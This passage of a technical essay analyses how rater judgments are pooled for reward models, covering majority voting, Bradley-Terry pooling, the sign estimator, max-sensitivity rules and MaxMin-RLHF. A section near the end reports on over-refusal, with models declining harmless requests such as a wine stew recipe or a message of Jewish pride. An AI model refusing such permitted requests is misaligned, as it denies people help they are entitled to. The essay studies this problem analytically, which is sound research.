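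| Mean rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority vote did, a difference of 0.084. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 0.035, so how the ratings were combined mattered more than whether they came from men or women.

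Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal, but the methods they compared also produced different amounts of training data. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many examples as keeping one per response, while requiring full agreement left only about 15% of the responses. Comparing the mean with the majority vote is fairer, because each gives one label per response. The mean did much better, even though it also removes disagreement, so its advantage may come more from keeping information about severity than from preserving dissent.

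The way Ali and colleagues took the majority vote supports this explanation. They used the most common rating on a five-point scale and broke ties at random. If three people rate a response 1, 3 and 5, this rule picks one of the three ratings by chance, while the mean is 3. With about three raters per response, such ties could easily be common, which would help explain why the majority vote did little better than a single rater. Reducing the scale to yes/no answers also weakened the effect, from −0.242 to −0.198, even with every remaining rating included.

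Human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time in a check of 50 responses. But a toxicity score doesn't measure whether training also caused over-refusal, so the largest reduction in toxicity isn't necessarily the best overall result.

### Condorcet's case for the majority

The best-known argument for majority voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it applies when one of two options is correct, every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then rises with each pair of added voters and approaches 100%.

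For a flaw that 70% of raters would catch, the theorem gives good reason to trust the majority. A panel of 11 catches it 92.2% of the time, compared with 70% for a single rater. But if each rater has only a 30% chance of catching a flaw, the condition that voters are right more often than not fails, and the majority's chance of catching it falls towards zero as the panel grows.

When most raters misjudge one kind of response, a majority vote can make accuracy on that kind worse even as it raises accuracy overall. Suppose each rater is right about 90% of ordinary responses but only 30% of those with a subtle flaw, and one response in ten has such a flaw. Replacing a single rater with a majority vote of 11 raises overall accuracy from 84% to 91%, but lowers accuracy on the subtly flawed responses from 30% to 8%. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the extra raters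 had helped.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Secret voting stops raters from copying each other, but as the encyclopedia points out, shared evidence, concepts or working conditions can still lead them to the same mistakes. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation of ρ, a common estimate of how many independent raters they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single AI judge outperformed the whole panel. Human raters who share a liking for polished writing could also provide fewer independent judgments than their number suggests.

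The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. If all ten raters had noticed the condescending remark and differed only in how much condescension they tolerate, there might not be one.

### When averaging is the right choice

Averaging works well when raters judge the same quality and their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. If a single score is typically off by one point, the average of nine is typically off by about a third of a point. The quality should also be one that most raters can perceive, such as the clarity of an explanation. Kraus and Kroll (2025) note in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that methods that treat disagreement as noise assume each item has one objective label.

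Averaging can also handle differences in strictness if the same people score every response, because the differences then cancel out, as they do in comparisons. If different people score different responses, the developer should correct for their thresholds before averaging. The median is safer when the main worry is an occasional slip, such as a rater entering 1 instead of 5.

When most raters miss a flaw, their errors all raise the score, so they don't cancel out. The developer can look for such flaws by asking raters what they saw in responses whose scores form two groups, like response B's 5s and 2s. This requires keeping the individual scores, because nine 4s and one 5 also have a mean of 4.1.

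## What Bradley-Terry pooling does to strong and well-informed preferences

Most reward models learn from pairwise choices instead of votes or scores. A rater's tolerance threshold cancels out of those choices, so strictness alone gives nobody extra influence. A rater who nearly always picks the same response, because the flaw matters a great deal to them or because they see it clearly, moves the pooled reward only a little more than a rater with a mild preference.

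### How other raters shrink the margin

Suppose responses A and B from the ten-rater example were equally polished. The seven raters who miss the condescending remark would choose at random, while the three who notice it would still choose A 95% of the time. A would win 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 63.5% of the comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry formula, turned around, gives the difference in reward that predicts a given share of wins P:

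r_A − r_B = log(P / (1 − P))

This margin is log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for the three raters who notice the remark and log(0.635 / 0.365) = 0.55 for all ten raters pooled. We should expect some shrinkage because the other seven don't care which response wins. But the ten individual margins average 0.88, so pooling shrinks the margin more than averaging would.

The size of the margin affects how often the trained model writes B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives the standard formula for the model that training aims to produce. The formula multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model starts equally likely to write A and B, and λ is 1, B has a probability of 5% with a margin of 2.94 and 36.5% with a margin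 of 0.55. With a weaker penalty of 0.25, the larger margin makes B rarer than one in 100,000, but with the diluted margin of 0.55 the model still writes B about 10% of the time.

In the original example, B is more polished, and the seven raters choose A only 30% of the time, while the other three choose it 95% of the time. A therefore wins 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 49.5% of comparisons. The pooled margin is −0.02, so the reward model ranks B, the flawed response, first. The individual margins are 2.94 for the three raters and −0.85 for the seven, and their average favors A by 0.29.

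The three raters could hardly have prevented this, because no rater can move the win rate by more than their own share of the comparisons. If they had chosen A every time, A would have won 51% of comparisons, for a margin of 0.04. If only two of the ten had noticed the remark, A could have won at most 44%, however much those two disliked it.

A large margin can also have two different causes. A rater may choose A 95% of the time because condescension upsets them, or because they are good at spotting it and mildly prefer to avoid it. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a margin of 2.94 in both cases, so pooling shrinks the margin in the same way whether it reflects strong feelings or good judgment.

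### Why the pooled reward counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there are more than two responses, pooling ranks them by their Borda count. In the usual version of this voting rule, each candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For pairwise choices, a response's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other responses.

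The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any reward. The proof is short. Training stops when no small change to any reward would reduce the loss. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for a response a gives

sum over rivals c of predicted P(a over c) = sum over rivals c of the actual share choosing a over c

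If we ignore a small term that keeps the rewards from growing without limit, the fitted rewards must predict the correct total number of wins for each response, even if they get individual pairings wrong. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted total because the formula gives it better odds against every rival. The rewards therefore rank the responses in the same order as their win totals.

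Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case in which this order differs from the order of average utility, where utility means how much a rater values a response. The version below has ten raters, who always choose the response they value more.

| | Response P | Response Q | Response R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for six raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for three raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for one rater | 0 | 1 | 2 |
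| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of wins | 60% | 65% | 25% |

P has by far the highest average utility, and six of the ten raters prefer it to either alternative. But the pooled reward ranks Q first, because Q beats R in nine cases out of ten while P beats R in only six. Including R puts Q ahead of P, even though R has the lowest average utility and is only one rater's favorite.

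Under Bradley-Terry pooling, the choice of responses to show raters can affect the ranking, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of raters and three responses. One group gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. The pooled reward also ranks the second response highest when the third makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, but at 4% it ranks the first response highest. Developers usually sample responses from their own models, and probably few choose the mix with this effect in mind.

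Pooling can also favor a response that no group strongly wants, which Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". In another of their examples, a third of raters value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value them at 0, 1 and 4, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it gets the highest reward.

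A test for the same effect used answers from 5,101 people whom the Pew Research Center had asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. It estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others would value each of the four possible answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moderately changing how often each answer came up for comparison changed the Borda winner. Participants never compared answers in pairs, so the test shows that such patterns of opinion exist, but not how often they distort reward models.

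Borda count discards information about the strength of preferences when raters always choose the response they value more. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count then equals its percentile among all the responses, calculated for each rater and averaged across raters. The six raters in the table who value P at 10 would have had the same effect if they had valued it at 4, since it would still have been their favorite. Raters who sometimes choose the response they like less reveal something about strength, because they make such choices less often when they care more.

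Pooling sometimes gets the order right. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that it orders responses by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. These conditions may roughly hold when the disagreement is ordinary noise, but they don't hold for the condescending remark, because all ten raters agree about A and split over B.

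### How confident raters lose weight

A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it can't give each response an independent reward. It learns how much various qualities of a response matter. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) analyzes pooling in this setting and shows exactly how much influence each rater has.

A list of numbers, x, describes how two responses differ, such as how much more polished and how much more respectful the first one is. Rater i has a matching list, b_i, called a preference vector, of how much each quality matters to that rater. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products gives the rater's margin, b_i · x. The rater picks the first response with probability σ(b_i · x), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

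Pooling fits a single vector b to everybody's choices. Setting the slope of the loss to zero now gives

average of x σ(b · x) = average over raters of x σ(b_i · x)

If the differences x follow independent standard bell curves, a result known as Stein's identity simplifies both sides. It replaces the average of x σ(b · x) with b times the average slope of σ. The slope of σ at a point where the rater picks the first response with probability p is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a yes/no choice with that probability. The condition becomes

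w(b) b = average over raters of w(b_i) b_i

where w is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs. In other words, pooling does average the raters' preference vectors, but first multiplies each by the variance of that rater's choices. The variance is 0.25 for a rater who chooses at random and 0.0475 for one who picks the same response 95% of the time. The more confidently a rater chooses, the less each unit of that rater's preference counts.

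With a single quality, b_i is a number measuring the strength of a rater's preference, and the rater's influence on the pooled reward is that strength times the weight.

| Strength of preference | Weight per unit of strength | Pull on the pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

A rater with a strength of 10 has only 1.9 times the pull of a rater with a strength of 1, so two raters with a strength of 1 in the opposite direction would outweigh that person. As a preference gets stronger, its pull keeps rising towards a ceiling of about 0.40, but its weight per unit of strength falls towards zero. Pull has a ceiling because a rater with a strength of 10 already picks the preferred response in almost every pair, so a rater with a strength of 100 would make nearly identical choices.

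When raters care about different qualities, this discount changes how much weight the reward model gives each one. Suppose nine raters care only about polish, with a strength of 1, and one cares only about respect, with a strength of 10. Averaging their preferences gives polish a weight of 0.9 and respect a weight of 1. In the pooled reward, the nine contribute 9 × 0.207 = 1.86 to polish and the tenth contributes 0.39 to respect, so polish counts 4.7 times as much as respect.

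The exact figures assume that differences between responses follow a bell curve, but real differences don't fit one neatly. The ceiling applies whatever the spread of differences, because a rater who always picks the preferred response can't show a stronger preference through further choices.

### The sign estimator

The sign estimator, a remedy proposed alongside this analysis, keeps the pooled data and the reward model but changes the loss. Standard training fits the model to the share of raters who chose each response, whereas the sign estimator's loss counts how often the model wrongly predicts which response most raters would choose.

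Bradley-Terry pooling recovers the direction of the average preference if raters' preferences are symmetric around that average. For every rater whose preference vector differs from the average in one direction, there must be another who differs by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the average margin between two responses is t, two such raters have margins of t + s and t − s. Their probabilities of picking the first response add up to more than 1 whenever t is positive, however large s is. The same is true for every other matched pair of raters, so the majority always picks the response that the average preference favors, and a reward model that learns to predict the majority's choices learns the direction of the average preference.

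Standard pooling can fail even under this assumption. In one counterexample, two equally large groups have preferences over two qualities. One group's preference vector is (2, −1) and the other's is (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0) and the second quality should get no weight. Pooling discounts the first group's preferences more because they are stronger, so that group's objection to the second quality no longer cancels the other group's liking for it. The pooled reward gives the second quality about 23% of the weight of the first, while the sign estimator gives it none.

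To test the method, the researchers used 200 simulated people, each based on one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. From these estimates, the researchers calculated the true average preference and compared it with what each method learned from a sample of choices. The standard reward differed from the average on which response was better in 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator differed in 8%. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people, the figures rose to 18% and 11%.

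Another approach was to sort the simulated people into groups and fit a separate reward to each. With two groups, this worked better than standard pooling but worse than the sign estimator, and results deteriorated with three or five groups. Usefully, the sign estimator doesn't require data on who made which choice. It also did better than standard training in later tests on real human feedback.

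The simulated people disagreed only mildly, though. For a typical pair of responses, two of them differed by about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to choose the first. One language model produced all their choices, which may have made them more alike than real people. Few of them were as far from the rest as the three raters who notice the remark, who differ from the other seven by 65 points.

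The symmetry assumption fails when a small group cares strongly and nobody on the other side cares as strongly. In the paper's example, 70% of raters prefer one response by a margin of 1 and the other 30% prefer the alternative by a margin of 10. The average margin is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, which favors the minority's choice. But standard pooling ranks the majority's response first because it wins 51.2% of comparisons, and it would still win 51.2% if the minority's margin were 1,000.

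The sign estimator predicts what most choices will be, so on any single pair it always picks the same winner as Bradley-Terry. In the ten-rater example, where A wins 49.5% of comparisons, it would also rank the condescending response higher. It can only do better by combining evidence from many pairs that share the same qualities.

### What pairwise choices cannot reveal

No other way of fitting the same data can reliably correct this. Suppose every member of a second group chooses A over B 49.5% of the time. The average margin is 0.29 for the ten raters and −0.02 for the second group, so A should rank first for the ten raters and B for the second group. If the data doesn't record who made each choice, both groups produce the same data, so any method that ranks A and B correctly for one group must rank them incorrectly for the other.

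Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters always choose the response they value more, their choices cannot always show which response has the higher average value. In their example, all raters value one response at 0. In one group, half the raters value the alternative at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both groups split evenly between the two responses, so their choices look the same. They recommend predicting a distribution of rewards for each response, which can at least alert a developer to the disagreement. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to raters who choose inconsistently, for any smooth function linking rewards to choice probabilities.

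Bradley-Terry pooling underweights the strongest preferences because the curve relating a rater's margin to the probability P of choosing A flattens out for large margins. If the curve were a straight line, the share of wins would give the average margin exactly. It is almost straight near the middle, where P is approximately 1/2 + margin/4, so comparisons between very similar responses contain information about the average margin that comparisons between very different ones lack.

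If a developer could make the differences between A and B a tenth as large, and every rater's margin shrank in proportion, A would win 50.7% of comparisons, which is the right order. This is also why the sign estimator's theory doesn't contradict the impossibility result, since the theory assumes symmetric preferences and data that includes pairs with arbitrarily small differences. But distinguishing 50.7% from a tie would take about 20,000 comparisons of that pair, and raters who can barely notice a condescending remark would probably miss a version one-tenth as bad.

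Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility this can cost. They put every rater's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and let each rater choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with margins equal to k times the difference in utility. A high k means that raters choose decisively. With k = 5, for example, a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. They define the distortion of a method as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each rater makes only one comparison, the distortion of every method is at least

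(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

This is about 2.5 for k = 5, so for any method there is some population of raters for whom it achieves at most about 40% of the highest possible average utility.

For large k, standard pooling has a distortion of at least about k, twice this minimum. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially in k. If developers choose the two responses in a pair in certain correlated ways, the distortion has no upper limit. Direct preference optimization has the same weakness, because in this analysis it is equivalent to training with a pooled reward model.

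Gölz and colleagues found that another method, Nash Learning from Human Feedback, comes as close to the minimum as any method can, with or without the penalty. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the example with P, Q and R, it would choose P, which six of ten raters prefer to either rival. But it would choose the condescending B over A, because B wins 50.5% of the time. Gölz and colleagues' results are also for the worst case, so they give little indication of how much utility a developer loses with typical raters.

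### What extra information would help

A developer who recorded which rater made each choice, and had enough comparisons from each of the ten, could easily see that three have a margin of about 2.94 and the others lean slightly the other way. Most datasets have too few choices per rater for this, so researchers have looked for information that is easier to collect.

Shirali and colleagues need only two choices from each rater to estimate how much margins vary between raters, and they use this estimate to correct direct preference optimization. When the average margin is positive, variation between raters pulls the share of wins down towards 50%, so a developer who knows the variation can partly undo the effect. The correction helps estimate the size of the average margin but doesn't always get its sign right. It would still put B slightly ahead for the ten raters, because the variance doesn't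 show that the strong preferences are all on one side.

The paper also considers the case in which every type of rater judges every pair. It proves that a direct method can then learn the average correctly, but only by ignoring every comparison on which the types disagree, and those are the comparisons that matter here. To use all of the data, a developer would have to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results, which costs more.

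Rankings can also help reveal the preferences of hidden groups of raters. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, 2026) found that these preferences become identifiable if raters compare three or more responses at a time. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses, so their rankings contained this kind of information. Splitting a ranking into pairs loses it unless the developer records which pairs came from the same ranking.

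Another possible signal is the time a rater takes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues modeled each choice as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends when the evidence for one response reaches a threshold. In this model, people decide faster when their preference is stronger, and the researchers showed that response times can be used to recover the average preference from anonymous data. But noticing a subtle flaw may also take time. A discerning rater who reads both responses twice before rejecting B could be mistaken for someone with a weak preference, while a rater who judges by polish may decide in seconds.

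### Whether average utility is the right target

In all of these results, the standard for pooling is how well it recovers average utility. Shirali and colleagues defend this target by arguing that choices reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to all of one rater's rewards wouldn't change any of that rater's choices, so it shouldn't change the ranking of responses either. Many aggregation rules fail this test. For instance, a rule that protects the least satisfied rater might protect someone else after the addition. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the raters' rewards passes. They favor equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

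Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where the average seems clearly better than Borda count. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer responses that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Pooling teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the minority who need them. An average would reflect how much more the information matters to those students.

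But averaging Bradley-Terry margins gives extra influence to anyone who chooses consistently, whatever the reason. Suppose one of ten raters dislikes a harmless phrase and rejects the response containing it 99.9% of the time, a margin of 6.9. The other nine prefer that response and choose it 67% of the time, for a margin of 0.71 each, or 6.4 in total. Averaging therefore favors the response without the phrase, even though nine of the ten raters prefer the other one. Pooling favors the response with the phrase, which wins 60% of comparisons. Because pooling caps each rater's influence, it can override raters who notice a real flaw, but it also limits the damage from an idiosyncratic rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and note that Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

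Margins also don't measure how much people care on a common scale. A rater with strong feelings but little patience may choose erratically and so have a smaller margin than a careful rater who is almost indifferent. Weighting margins equally therefore doesn't mean showing equal concern for people.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, 2026) instead proposes estimating what share of the population holds each view and aligning the model with the groups in proportion to their size. This would stop a narrow majority from deciding everything, and it limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. It makes less sense for a flaw that most people miss. A model that included the condescending remark 70% of the time would be proportional to the raters' choices, but perhaps few of the seven would want that once somebody had pointed the remark out.

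Average utility has the same problem, because it takes the seven raters' preferences as they are. In the ten-rater example, it happens to favor A. If only two raters had noticed the remark, the average margin would have been 0.2 × 2.94 − 0.8 × 0.85 = −0.09, and B would have ranked first even with perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences. To rank A first, the developer would have to give each of the two raters who noticed the remark more weight than each of the eight who didn't.

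## Letting the most sensitive rater decide

The simplest way to give more weight to raters who notice a flaw is the max-sensitivity rule, which gives each response the verdict of the rater who objects to it most. A single flag is enough to reject a response if raters give yes/no flags, and the lowest score is used if they give scores.

In the ten-rater example, the lowest score is 4 for response A and 2 for response B, so A wins. A would win even if only one of the ten had noticed the condescending remark. With five raters drawn at random from a population where 30% notice the remark, B loses 83% of the time, compared with 47% when the developer averages the scores and 16% under a majority vote.

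### When one objection is enough

The best argument for the rule is that one kind of mistake can cost far more than the other. Accepting a response that helps someone make a poison could cost lives, while rejecting a sound answer usually costs a user some time. Let M be the cost of accepting a flawed response, R the cost of rejecting a sound one, and p the probability that the response is flawed, given what the raters said. Accepting the response has an expected cost of pM, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. The developer should therefore reject it when

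M / R > (1 − p) / p

An objection that is right half the time justifies rejection whenever a missed flaw does more harm than a needless rejection. If the objection is right only 10% of the time, a missed flaw has to be more than nine times as harmful as a needless rejection.

The probability that an objection is right also depends on what the other raters said. Suppose one response in ten is flawed, and each rater independently flags 30% of flawed responses and 5% of sound ones. If exactly one of n raters objects, Bayes' theorem turns the condition into

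M / R > 9 × (0.05 / 0.30) × (0.95 / 0.70)^(n−1)

The 9 is the ratio of sound to flawed responses before anyone judges them. One objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by six, and each rater who doesn't object lowers them by about a quarter. For a single objection to justify rejection, accepting a flawed response must therefore be at least 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a sound one when a rater works alone, 5.1 times as bad with a panel of five, and 23 times as bad with a panel of ten. If it is more than about 191 times as bad, the developer should reject even responses that none of the ten object to, so a panel like this can't clear any response when the possible harm is grave enough.

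Raters' silence is evidence against a flaw only if they could have noticed it. If a remark is insulting in a dialect that only one of ten raters speaks, the developer learns nothing from the other nine's silence, and the objection should count as if that rater had worked alone.

The max-sensitivity rule also gives every rater the same veto, even though some raters' objections are better evidence of a flaw. The discerning rater from the signal detection example flagged 80% of flawed responses and 5% of sound ones, so an objection from this rater alone justifies rejection at any cost ratio above 0.56. The strict rater flagged 80% of flawed responses and 50% of sound ones, so an objection from that rater alone justifies rejection only at cost ratios above 5.6.

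### A standard that tightens with every added rater

If each rater has a chance q of objecting, the chance that at least one of n raters objects is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table shows this chance for a flaw that 30% of raters catch and for sound responses that each rater wrongly flags 5% of the time.

| Objections needed for rejection | Flawed responses caught | Sound responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
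| 1 of 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 1 of 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 1 of 10 | 97% | 40% |
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 2.3% |
| 2 of 10 | 85% | 8.6% |

As the panel grows from one rater to ten, the share of sound responses it rejects rises eightfold, though no rater's view has changed. If 100 of every 1,000 responses are flawed, a panel of ten rejects 97 of them, along with about 360 of the 900 sound ones. A developer who adds raters to make the labels more reliable therefore also tightens the standard. In a dataset with three to five raters per item, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, the standard would vary from item to item.

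The panel can also be less discerning than its best member. If the lenient, strict and discerning raters from the earlier example judge independently, at least one of them objects to 98% of flawed responses and 62% of sound ones. With a lower threshold, the discerning rater alone could catch the same 98% while objecting to only 33% of sound responses. Most of the panel's extra rejections come from the strict rater.

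Requiring a second objection prevents most mistaken rejections, because raters who err independently seldom object to the same sound response. A 2-of-5 rule catches more flaws than a single rater and rejects fewer sound responses. A 2-of-10 rule catches slightly more flaws than a 1-of-5 rule and makes less than half as many mistaken rejections. A second objection adds less, though, if both raters share the same misconceptions.

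A 2-of-n rule still gets stricter as n grows. The developer can avoid this by requiring objections from a set share of the panel instead of a fixed number of raters. With 100 raters, a rule that requires 20 objections catches 99% of the flaws that 30% of raters notice and almost never rejects a sound response. But it nearly always accepts a response whose flaw only 3% of raters notice. No rule that only counts objections can separate such responses from sound ones that 5% of raters wrongly flag.

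Using the lowest score has the same problem. Suppose raters' scores for a response follow a bell curve centered on its true quality. The lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five raters, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with 100. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, the lowest score for a response that deserves a 4 averages about 3.1 with five raters, 2.8 with ten and 2.0 with 100.

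This shift cancels out when the developer compares responses with equally many raters and equally scattered scores. Otherwise the rule penalizes a response for having more raters or more varied scores. With five raters, a response with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected lowest score of 2.6. A duller response with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected lowest score of 2.8, so it would usually win. The larger spread may come from a flaw that only some raters notice, which the rule is meant to detect, or from the raters' scoring habits. A low quantile of a predicted spread of scores, such as the tenth percentile, would at least not keep falling as the panel grows.

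### Training on the strictest raters' mistakes

Mistaken rejections do more damage when a developer trains a model on them. Suppose one of ten raters objects to any mention of alcohol. Under a majority vote, this aversion never affects the labels. In soft labels, it adds one objection in ten to responses that mention alcohol. Under the max-sensitivity rule, every response that mentions alcohol is labeled "reject", so the reward model can learn the pattern. The language model then learns to refuse a request for a stew recipe with wine. Legal rules on hypersensitive people often try to prevent one person's aversion from setting the standard for everybody in this way.

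Random slips do less harm than consistent aversions. The slips are spread over all kinds of responses, so the reward model can't link them to any particular content, although they do narrow the gap between sound and flawed responses. Consistent aversions accumulate because the rule adds each rater's aversions to everyone else's.

Refusing is the easiest way for the language model to avoid every item on the combined list, since a refusal rarely contains anything harmful. The developer could also let raters object to needless refusals. But if one rater objects to answering a request and another objects to refusing it, both responses fail, and the developer can't use the rule to choose between them.

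Over-refusal can be a serious problem. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly from earlier generations. The models' over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One model declined to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech, and also refused to respond to a message expressing pride in being Jewish.

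Refusing more did not reliably make these models safer. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (unsafe answers to harmful requests) was only −0.03.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Some models evidently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than others do, just as some raters are more discerning than others. But making a given model more cautious can still lead it to refuse more harmless requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared two existing safety methods on reasoning models. R2D made models refuse many harmful requests but often substantially increased refusals of harmless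 ones. SafeChain reduced needless refusals but gave limited protection.

Over-refusal can also hurt the people a low threshold is meant to protect. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. A developer who penalizes a response whenever any member of these groups objects might reduce insults against them but leave them with a less useful model. But the tests didn't compare aggregation rules, so they don't show how much over-refusal the max-sensitivity rule would add.

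Models can over-refuse even when every label is correct. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace the problem to harmless words and phrasings in harmful training requests. The model learns to refuse in response to these as well as to the harmful content. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that over-refusal appears early in safety training. According to the paper, harmful requests and harmless lookalikes affect the model in similar ways, so teaching it to refuse one kind makes it more likely to refuse the other.

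*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines individual training updates in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The updates from different harmful requests were very similar, so they added up to a strong push towards refusal. For harmless lookalikes, this push was closer to the update that would teach the model to refuse than to the one that would teach it to help. The proposed method leaves the updates from harmful requests intact but removes the part of the lookalikes' updates that lies along the main refusal directions. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. Compared with the next-best methods, the method improved over-refusal results by up to 14% and safety by up to 1.2%.

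This remedy depends on correct labels for the harmless lookalikes. Under the max-sensitivity rule, one mistaken objection is enough to label a lookalike harmful, and the mislabelled request then strengthens the push towards refusal instead of counteracting it. Raters probably also misjudge lookalikes more often than any other kind of request.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can apply the same idea to groups of raters instead of individuals. The best-known method is *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which follows the egalitarian principle that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. It looks for the language model that maximizes

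minimum over groups u of (average of r_u − λ × drift)

Here r_u is the reward that group u gives the model's responses, and λ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

To group the raters, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each reward model to its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

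Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with opposing tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time, but when the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing. A language model trained on that reward beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF achieved 57.5% and 60%. The minority therefore gained without any loss to the majority here, though the test used only 50 prompts.

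MaxMin-RLHF is less affected by extreme scores because each group's reward averages over many raters. With two equally satisfied groups of 50 raters, the lower of the two averages would fall only about 0.08 standard deviations of an individual score below the true value. The method also compares each group's average over all responses, so no group can veto an individual response. A group could still see an occasional condescending remark if it liked the other responses enough.

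### Which group counts as worst off

To find the group with the lowest reward, a developer has to compare rewards between groups. But the zero point of each group's Bradley-Terry rewards is arbitrary.

Suppose one group gives response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, and another gives the reverse. Ignoring the drift penalty, the max-min solution is for the model to produce each response half the time, which gives both groups an average of 0.5. If the second group's rewards are instead 10 for A and 11 for B, which would produce the same data, the first group is always worse off, and the model produces only A.

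The developer could remove this arbitrariness by setting the starting model's average reward to zero for every group and comparing improvements. The units would still be a problem, because a group's rewards for different responses are closer together when its raters choose inconsistently or are indifferent. In the example above, suppose the second group gives A a reward of 0 and B only 0.2. The max-min solution is then to write B five times out of six. This favors the group with the weaker preference, which is nearly the opposite of letting the most sensitive raters decide.

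A result in *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) points to the same conclusion. The paper identifies the worst-off group as the one whose own ideal model spreads its probability most evenly over responses. A group with weak preferences fits this description, since it gives a model little reason to favor any particular response. But the result applies only if each group's zero point has already been fixed.

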